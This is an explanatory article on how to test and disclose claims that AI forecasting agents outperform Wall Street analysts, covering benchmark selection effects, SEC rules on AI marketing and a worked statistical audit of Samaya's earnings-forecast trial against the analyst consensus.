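A vendor with only one version can do something similar by choosing the companies or the error measure after the test. Five industries and four error measures give 20 results to pick from, although these overlap.

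Selection of this kind has already affected a well-known ranking. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to its website to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes. The researchers also entered several private variants on the real site and found that this could raise a company's ranking even when the models were identical.

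Stopping when ahead works in much the same way. If an agent and the analysts are equally accurate, the agent has a 50% chance of leading on a date fixed in advance. But if the vendor checks the running average every quarter and ends the test as soon as the agent leads, the vendor has a 73% chance of being able to report a win within four quarters and an 80% chance within eight. These figures assume that the quarters are independent and that chance is equally likely to help either side.

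### From a benchmark score to a claim about analysts

Sometimes the score is fine but the vendor overstates what it means. *An AI Just Outperformed Wall Street Analysts on SEC Filings* reports that Fintool's AI scored 98% on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, against 31% for GPT-4o with internet search. Fintool concludes that its model "can now outperform human equity analysts at reading and understanding SEC filings". The announcement doesn't give any analyst's score, the number of questions Fintool answered, or who graded the answers.

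Only 150 of FinanceBench's 10,231 questions are public, according to *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026). *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) sorted the 141 public questions whose documents were still available. Of these, 53 asked for a single figure, 47 for a complex calculation, and only two for the main causes of a change. Each question concerns one document, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026), and the documents average 143 pages.

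Chartered financial analysts wrote the answers. With the right filing open and enough time, another analyst might also score 98%, or might get tired and misread a table. The evidence supports only the claim that Fintool's system beat GPT-4o on FinanceBench. Fintool may well be right that its AI is also better than analysts at this task, since AI is good at searching long documents.

The company later made a larger claim in *Why General AI Falls Short in Finance*, where Bustamante and Provost report that Fintool's fourth version answered 45 of 50 questions correctly on the public part of Vals AI's Finance Agent Benchmark. They write that Claude Sonnet 4.5 "managed only 28" and o3 24. The two models' numbers appear to be their scores from Vals AI's own evaluation, 55.3% and 48.3%, converted to counts out of 50. If so, Fintool and the two models did not answer the same questions.

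A developer can tune its product to the public questions before the test. Even without such tuning, a score of 45 out of 50 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 79% to 96%.

Although the benchmark has no accuracy score for humans, Bustamante and Provost write that Fintool completes a junior analyst's task "with higher accuracy". In *Introducing Fintool v4*, Bustamante calls the product "able to do the job of a mid-level equity analyst", although answering questions about filings is a small part of that job. He usefully describes two of the five failures, including a Boeing question on which the AI left out the tax effect of higher interest costs. If Fintool fixes those errors and runs the same 50 questions again, its score will rise whether or not it does better on new ones.

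### Safeguards, in the order a tester needs them

The first step, before anyone makes a forecast, is to file a plan with a public registry that dates it and shows every later change. The plan sets the companies, the baseline, the main measure, the margin and the last quarter of the test. Vendors can still try any number of versions on old data and enter the best one, because the registered test measures that version on results nobody has seen.

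Next, someone outside the company has to hold the forecasts. A vendor can prove that a file existed by a certain date by publishing its hash, a short string that a program calculates from the file and that changes if anyone alters a single digit. After the results come out, anyone can check the file against the hash. But a vendor could publish the hashes of 20 different files and later open only the best one. A university or an accounting firm should therefore receive the forecasts themselves, and the plan should allow only one file per quarter.

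The vendor should report every run on the test companies, including crashes and missing forecasts. Readers can allow for the vendor picking its best version if they know how many it tried. A single version needs 32 wins out of 50 to be reasonably convincing, but the best of 20 versions needs 36 for about the same strength of evidence.

Outsiders also need enough data to check the result, which they rarely get. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published AI test results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported comparable scores, they differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Where developers and outsiders had both reported scores, developers had provided none of the details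 needed to repeat the test, while outsiders had provided 16.6%.

Whoever publishes the result should disclose who paid for the test. An outside tester who hopes for repeat business from a vendor is in a similar position to an analyst at a bank who covers one of the bank's clients. FINRA's rule stops bankers from reviewing draft research reports, and a test contract could bar the vendor from editing the findings or blocking publication. The tester's fee should be the same whether the AI agent or the human analysts win.

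The last safeguard is to repeat the test over several quarters. One of the equally good versions has a 10% chance of winning on 30 or more companies in a quarter, but only about one chance in 10,000 of doing so four quarters in a row. The real chance is somewhat higher because companies' surprises are linked within a quarter, but a lucky winner will usually do worse in later quarters.

### What securities law asks of AI claims

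The SEC has already punished firms for false claims about AI, which it calls AI washing. In March 2024, it announced settlements with two investment advisers (SEC, 2024). Delphia had said it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting successful companies, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

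Later that year the SEC settled with another adviser, its parent company, the parent's chief executive and a board member over claims about automated AI trading, as the law firm Seward & Kissel (2024) reported. In autumn 2026 the SEC sued two shell entities, alleging that they impersonated real advisers and used nonexistent AI trading signals to take $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes the case.

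In all four cases, the SEC said the AI was missing or misdescribed. None was about a real agent whose maker exaggerated how accurate it was compared with human analysts.

The rule closest to that problem is the SEC's Marketing Rule for investment advisers, which was set out in *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) and has applied since November 2022. *SEC Marketing Rule (Rule 206(4)-1)*, a guide by the compliance company Sedric, explains that an advertisement may not contain an untrue statement of a material fact, or omit one if the omission makes the advertisement misleading. Advisers must also have a reasonable basis for believing that they can substantiate their factual claims if the SEC asks.

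The rule has stricter conditions for hypothetical performance, meaning results that no portfolio of the adviser achieved. Slides from GIPS Standards' *SEC Marketing Rule* (2026) list backtests (trials on past data) as an example. Advisers who advertise hypothetical performance need written procedures, suitable disclosures and records, and must consider who will read the material. Most enforcement under the rule has involved hypothetical performance, according to Private Equity Law Report's *Navigating Persistent Challenges and Ambiguities of the Marketing Rule*. These conditions would apply to a backtest of an AI's stock picks, but probably not to a table of earnings forecast errors, because it reports no investment returns.

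| Safeguard | What the Marketing Rule asks of an adviser |
|---|---|
| Plan registered in advance | Nothing comparable |
| Forecasts held by a third party | Nothing comparable; advisers keep their own records |
| Every run reported | No general duty, but hiding the failures may make a claim misleading |
| Data open to audit | Evidence for the SEC on request, not for the public |
| Funding disclosed | Disclosure of payment for endorsements and ratings |
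| Repetition over several quarters | Nothing for forecast accuracy |

A company that only sells research software may not be an investment adviser. If it isn't, the Marketing Rule doesn't cover it, but general laws against fraud and deceptive advertising do. A registered adviser that repeats the vendor's claim in its own advertising would need evidence for it.

In 2026 the SEC is watching AI claims but has written no specific rule on how to test them. David Woodcock, its enforcement director, told Reuters in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures to investors (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes two earlier steps, neither of which created a rule. In June 2024, SEC staff said they would consider whether companies had a reasonable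 basis for claims about AI's prospects, and in December 2025 an advisory committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI. The staff's January 2026 guidance on the Marketing Rule covered advisory fees and testimonials (Mayer Brown, 2026, *SEC Staff Publishes New Marketing Rule FAQs*).

For now, a buyer probably can't rely on the SEC to have checked a vendor's accuracy claim. The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2027 still include "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now have to use for AI (SEC, 2026). But *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) reports a law firm's observation that the emphasis has moved from what firms say about their own AI to how they protect themselves from threats such as deepfakes. The number of SEC enforcement actions fell again in fiscal 2026, to 348, according to *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*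 (WilmerHale, 2026), though the agency's leadership says it does not measure success by case counts. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) argues for more aggressive enforcement.

### Cost, licensed data and trade secrets

Registration and hashing cost almost nothing. At an assumed $5 per forecast, covering 100 companies a quarter for the 18 quarters needed to show a match costs $9,000. The license for analysts' forecasts and the custodian's time cost more, and vendors can reasonably object to the expense, but the biggest burden is the wait of four and a half years. A start-up that can't wait that long can make one of the smaller claims that four quarters support.

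Licensed data is a harder problem, because the companies that sell consensus forecasts restrict republication. Publishing only the consensus's error for each forecast doesn't get around this. Reported earnings are public, so a reader who sees that the consensus missed by 4 cents knows it was 4 cents above or below the reported figure. The vendor can instead publish its agent's forecasts, the scoring program, the exact date and settings of each data download, and the consensus's average error for each quarter. Anyone with a subscription can then repeat the calculation, and the custodian should do so before publication.

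Trade secrets need not prevent outside testing, because a tester needs the agent's forecasts, not its prompts or code, and can run the agent through an ordinary customer account. Keeping the questions secret can improve a test. FinanceBench's unpublished questions are more useful for checking vendors' claims than its 150 public ones, as long as someone other than the vendor runs them.

### What a claim should disclose

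Reuel and colleagues point out that long reporting forms tend to go unused, so the list below should fit on one page. Testers who recruit their own analysts can add Wei and colleagues' checklist for human baselines.

1. The claim in one sentence, with the quantity forecast, the horizon, the accounting basis and the margin.
2. The agent's name, version, tools and underlying model, with the model's knowledge cutoff.
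3. The list of companies the claim covers, how the tester drew the sample, and every company that dropped out.
4. The human side: one analyst, one firm or a consensus, the supplier of the forecasts, their median age, and whatever the tester knows about the analysts' use of AI.
5. The moment of each forecast and the information each side had, including whether the agent could see the consensus.
6. The main measure and its formula, with the results on the other common measures beside it.
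7. The scores of a simple rule and of the bias-corrected consensus on the same companies.
8. The place and date of registration, and every later change to the plan.
9. The name of whoever held the forecasts, and when they received them.
10. The number of versions and runs on the test companies, with the results of all of them and a count of missing forecasts.
11. The gap between the agent and the analysts in each quarter and for each type of company, with the range that luck could explain.
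12. For written reports, who graded them, whether the graders could tell which were the AI's, and how often they agreed.
13. Who paid for the test, who chose the tester, and whether anyone could have stopped publication.
14. What outsiders can check, what the vendor is withholding, and why.
15. The parts of an analyst's job that the test left out.

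## A worked audit: an AI forecaster against the Wall Street consensus

In October 2026 Samaya, a start-up that sells AI research tools to banks and hedge funds, told a Fortune journalist that it could predict company results more accurately than Wall Street's analysts. The journalist asked for proof, and *AI beats analysts in predicting quarterly earnings, study shows* (Roberts, 2026) describes the test that followed. Fortune and Samaya selected 50 companies in ten sectors, all due to report between 26 October and 5 November. At least a day before each company reported, Samaya forecast its EPS or revenue, whichever was more important. Fortune recorded the forecasts next to Bloomberg's consensus and added the actual figures as they came out. Samaya's forecast was closer than the consensus for 40 of the 50 companies.

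The test avoided several of the worst mistakes. It was a forward test, so the results could not leak to the AI. A journalist kept the record, published the total, and named several of the companies on which Samaya lost. He also named the supplier of the consensus and warned that one earnings season is a small sample. The test also used a real baseline, the number that investors look up.

### How much 40 wins out of 50 can rule out

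Ordinary luck is not a plausible explanation for Samaya's result. If its forecasts had been exactly as good as the consensus, it would have had an even chance of winning on each company, and the probability of 40 or more wins would have been about one in 84,000. Even if a vendor had secretly entered the best of 20 such versions, the probability would have been only about one in 4,200.

The 95% interval for Samaya's win rate is about 67% to 89%. It is calculated as if the 50 results were independent, but they all came from the same eleven days. If wins at any two companies had a correlation of just 0.05, the 50 results would carry as much information as about 14 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 54% to 93%.

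Neither interval applies to other earnings seasons, and this one was unusual. According to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026), S&P 500 companies were reporting earnings only 2.7% above estimates, the narrowest margin in about four years, compared with a five-year average of 7.5%. A system that tends to forecast above the consensus might do better in a season of large beats and much worse at the start of a recession.

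### Adding 2% to the consensus

Analysts tend to lower their forecasts until companies can beat them, so an even chance is the wrong baseline. By 6 November, 88% of S&P 500 companies had reported, and 84% of those had beaten the consensus on EPS, according to FactSet data reported by MarketWatch. Anyone who forecasts slightly above the consensus therefore starts with a large advantage.

A rule that adds 2% to the consensus forecast is more accurate than the consensus whenever the company's result is more than 1% above the consensus. For example, if the consensus is $1.00, the rule forecasts $1.02, so it is closer whenever the company reports more than $1.01, the halfway point.

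The share of results that clear this bar must be lower than 84%, since some beats are tiny. Good data are scarce, but an unsigned analysis on sheets.works of 1,419 recent S&P 500 earnings surprises found a spike between +1% and +5%, which suggests that most beats are big enough. The table gives the rule's expected score for different shares of tiny beats, assuming that the 50 companies beat the consensus as often as the index did and that Fortune scored them all on EPS. The last column is the chance that a forecaster with the same win rate as the rule would win 40 or more.

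| Beats of 1% or less | Results more than 1% above the consensus | Rule's expected wins out of 50 | Chance of 40 or more wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 42 | 83% |
| One beat in ten | 76% | 38 | 30% |
| One beat in five | 67% | 34 | 3% |

So a rule that requires no AI would probably have won between 34 and 38 times. Samaya's 40 wins are only a little better, though they looked overwhelming when compared with a coin flip.

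The rule would have done worse on the companies that Fortune scored on revenue. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026) reported that by 23 October, 83% of companies had beaten EPS forecasts but only 66% had beaten revenue forecasts.

But a smaller addition wins more often. Adding 0.1% to the consensus gives a closer forecast whenever the actual result is more than 0.05% above the consensus, which covers nearly every beat. At the index's rates, that rule would have won about 42 times if all 50 companies had been scored on EPS, 33 times if all had been scored on revenue, and 39 times with two-thirds on EPS. Its forecasts would have been almost identical to the consensus, which shows a weakness of counting wins. Samaya has a good reply, since Roberts writes that most of Samaya's wins were by a considerable margin, which a rule that moves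 the consensus by 0.1% cannot achieve.

A forecaster could have predicted that raising the consensus forecasts would do well. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) reported in early September that 87% of companies had beaten EPS forecasts in the previous quarter and 77% had beaten revenue forecasts. The choice of 2% is more open to dispute. Adding 7.5%, the five-year average surprise, would have beaten the consensus only when results were more than 3.75% above it, so it would have won less often.

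### The five companies with all three figures

Roberts gives Samaya's forecast, the consensus and the actual result for five companies. Revenue is in billions of dollars.

| Company and figure | Consensus | Consensus plus 2% | Samaya | Actual | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, revenue | 34.77 | 35.47 | 34.52 | 34.31 | Samaya |
| UPS, adjusted EPS | $1.62 | $1.652 | $1.65 | $1.67 | Rule, by a quarter of a cent |
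| Palantir, revenue | 2.18 | 2.22 | 2.30 | 2.31 | Samaya |
| Permian Resources, EPS | $0.625 | $0.638 | $0.69 | $0.69 | Samaya |
| Yum Brands, EPS | $1.49 | $1.52 | $1.42 | $1.56 | Rule |

The rule and Samaya each beat the consensus on four of the five companies, with the rule losing only on Verizon and Samaya only on Yum Brands. This tie doesn't show how they compare on the other 45 companies, because the journalist picked these five, mostly as notable wins and a notable miss.

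The individual wins are more informative than the score. Samaya correctly forecast that Verizon's revenue would come in below the consensus, so no rule that adds something to the consensus could have won there. For Palantir, it forecast revenue 5.5% above the consensus, and the actual figure was 6.0% above. For Permian Resources, it forecast the whole 10% surprise. If the other wins look like these, Samaya can identify which companies will beat the consensus by a lot and which will miss, which a flat rule can't do.

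Yum Brands is the counterexample. Samaya expected EPS 7 cents below the consensus, and the company reported 7 cents above it.

The test for copying in the section on herding uses a slope to measure how much of an agent's disagreement with the consensus turns out to be justified, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. For these five companies, measured in percentages, the slope is about 0.5, but it is about 1.0 without Yum Brands. Because one company changes the result that much, the slope is worth calculating only on all 50.

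Fortune's spreadsheet contains everything needed for that. It would also allow a simpler check, looking only at the companies whose results fell below the consensus. Suppose there were ten. If Samaya won on six of them, it has real skill at spotting disappointments. If it won on none, all 40 wins came from companies that beat the consensus, and slightly raising each consensus estimate would have won on nearly all of those too.

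### Which figure and which consensus

Scoring each company on its most important figure is reasonable, since investors in Palantir watch revenue growth while investors in UPS watch profit. But it gives whoever chooses the figure some influence over the result. On the morning of 5 November, inside the test's dates, 24/7 Wall St. listed these six companies in a row:

| Company | EPS compared with estimate | Revenue compared with estimate |
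|---|---|---|
| Unity | +27.5% | +9.6% |
| Rockwell Automation | +5.2% | −3.2% |
| Global Payments | 0.0% | +3.9% |
| Bentley Systems | +8.9% | +0.2% |
| Zoetis | +15.8% | +3.9% |
| TripAdvisor | −18.3% | −3.5% |

The "plus 2%" rule would have won on EPS for four of the six companies and on revenue for three. Choosing whichever measure favored the rule for each company would have given it five wins, and choosing the other measure would have given it two.

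Samaya submitted a forecast for only one figure per company, either EPS or revenue, so nobody could have switched to the other after the results came out. It could still have gained an advantage if it helped choose the figure and favored those it was more confident about. Samaya did help select the companies, which raises the same concern. A tester can remove both concerns by drawing companies at random and scoring each on both EPS and revenue.

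The comparison also needs a fixed accounting basis. S&P Global, one of Samaya's losses, reported EPS of $4.45 under GAAP and $4.58 after adjustments (Pham 2026, *S&P Global (SPGI) Q3 2026 Earnings*). That 13-cent difference could easily change which forecast was closer.

The comparison may also favor Samaya on timing, because it could forecast as late as the day before the results, while a consensus taken that day may include forecasts that analysts published weeks earlier. Permian Resources, an oil producer, is the obvious case to check. MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026) reports that energy companies drove the season's surprises after the war in Iran pushed up crude prices. Anyone can look up the oil price, so an agent that recalculated the company's profit in late October could easily beat an analyst who had last done so in August, more because of timing than skill.

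Fortune could check how much this matters by asking Bloomberg for the individual forecasts, dropping those more than 30 days old and recounting the wins. If 38 of the 40 wins remain, stale forecasts were not the explanation, but if only 28 remain, they were a large part of it.

### Where Samaya lost, and what it had read

Maithra Raghu, Samaya's chief executive, told Roberts that the consensus was usually more accurate for very big companies that attract large volumes of private research. She said most of that research was not in Samaya's training material, which came from public sources such as filings, news reports and interview transcripts.

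Amazon and Google fit her account. Both fell short of revenue expectations, and the analysts came closer than Samaya to the actual figures. (The "plus 2%" rule would have lost on both as well.) Yum Brands and PayPal, on which Samaya also lost, fit less clearly, and Samaya won on Verizon, a very big company. Another explanation is that giant companies have more analysts, who update their forecasts more often, so the consensus is fresher and more of the individual errors cancel. That would make the consensus harder to beat even if private research added nothing.

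Ten losses are too few to choose between these explanations, and Raghu offered hers after seeing the results. But a second test could check it. If she is right, Samaya's lead should shrink as companies get bigger.

Her account also doesn't make clear whether Samaya's system had seen the consensus. It probably had, because news reports were among its sources. Samaya says its agents combine a client's own knowledge with filings, transcripts and licensed financial data, but that doesn't establish what the system had in this test. If it had the consensus, it may simply have learned to forecast a little above it.

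Raghu said Samaya will probably add analysts' notes to its training data, though she worried that they could teach the system the same pull towards the consensus. Roberts (2026) gives a similar reason for Samaya's win in a follow-up article, *Why companies’ earnings always seem to ‘beat’ consensus estimates*. He writes that an AI doesn't feel peer pressure and managers can't talk it into a low number. He quotes the head of research at Zacks, a firm that compiles consensus forecasts, as saying that "there is safety in numbers" and that analysts with strong convictions typically move towards what others predict.

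Deliberately low forecasts may well be part of the explanation, but an investor can undo their average effect by adding a couple of percent.

### Verdict

For those 50 companies in that season, Samaya's forecasts were closer to the results than Bloomberg's consensus far more often than chance would explain. An investor relying on the consensus would usually have been better off using Samaya's numbers instead.

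It is still unclear whether Samaya is more accurate than a corrected consensus. The Verizon, Palantir and Permian Resources forecasts and Roberts's remark about wide margins suggest that it has some information a flat rule lacks. The win count alone can't establish this, because a rule that anyone could apply in a spreadsheet would have come close to 40 wins. The results support the claim that Samaya was more accurate than the published consensus on 40 of 50 companies last quarter, but not yet the claim that it is better than Wall Street's analysts.

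### A redesigned test for the next four quarters

Fortune and Samaya could run a better version with little extra work. The claim to test might read:

> On 14 December 2026 a university will draw 100 companies at random from the S&P 500, 20 from the largest 100 and 80 from the rest. For four quarters, Samaya will forecast each company's street EPS and revenue by 4 p.m. New York time on the 45th trading day after its previous results. The baseline is Bloomberg's consensus at that deadline, excluding forecasts more than 30 days old, plus its typical past error for companies of that type. Samaya's EPS forecast will be closer than the baseline on at least 234 of the 400 results, and its average relative error will be smaller than the baseline's.

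The date matters because companies that reported in mid-October reach their 45th trading day in mid-December, while Microsoft, which reported on 28 October, reaches it on 4 January.

The target of 234 wins, or 58.5%, comes from the arithmetic in the section on scoring. With 100 companies a quarter and a correlation of 0.01 between companies in the same quarter, a win rate over four quarters has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Because there are only four quarterly averages, the standard error is multiplied by 2.35, so a forecaster no better than the baseline should finish above about 58.3% only one time in twenty. The university should first estimate the correlation from earlier seasons and raise the target if the correlation is above 0.01. Ties count as half a win.

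That looks like a much lower bar than the 80% Samaya has already achieved, but the corrected consensus is harder to beat. If Samaya's true win rate against it is 65%, Samaya should nearly always pass. If the rate is 55%, Samaya will usually fail despite being slightly better than the baseline, and it would then be fair to publish the range of plausible win rates. The second condition, on average error, stops Samaya from passing with many narrow wins and a few misses like the one on Yum Brands.

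Some further details would make the result more useful:

- **Custody.** The university holds the registered plan and receives one file of forecasts, which Samaya can't replace later.
- **Second forecast.** Samaya also forecasts on the day before each result, as it did for Fortune. Publishing both sets would show how much of its lead depends on forecasting late.
- **Free rivals.** The university scores the raw consensus, "consensus plus 2%" and a forecast that repeats the same quarter of the previous year.
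- **The consensus as an input.** Samaya states whether its system can see analysts' forecasts. If it can, Samaya runs the system a second time without them.
- **Changes to the system.** Samaya may add analysts' notes or switch models, but it logs the date so that readers can compare the quarters before and after.
- **Company size.** The university reports the largest 100 companies separately. Four quarters would give 80 results for them, enough to reveal a big gap of the kind Raghu's account predicts.

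Fortune can publish a running tally each quarter, as long as nobody ends the test early because one side is ahead. In the meantime, it could apply the "plus 2%" rule to its existing spreadsheet in a few minutes and publish how many of the 50 companies the rule would have won.
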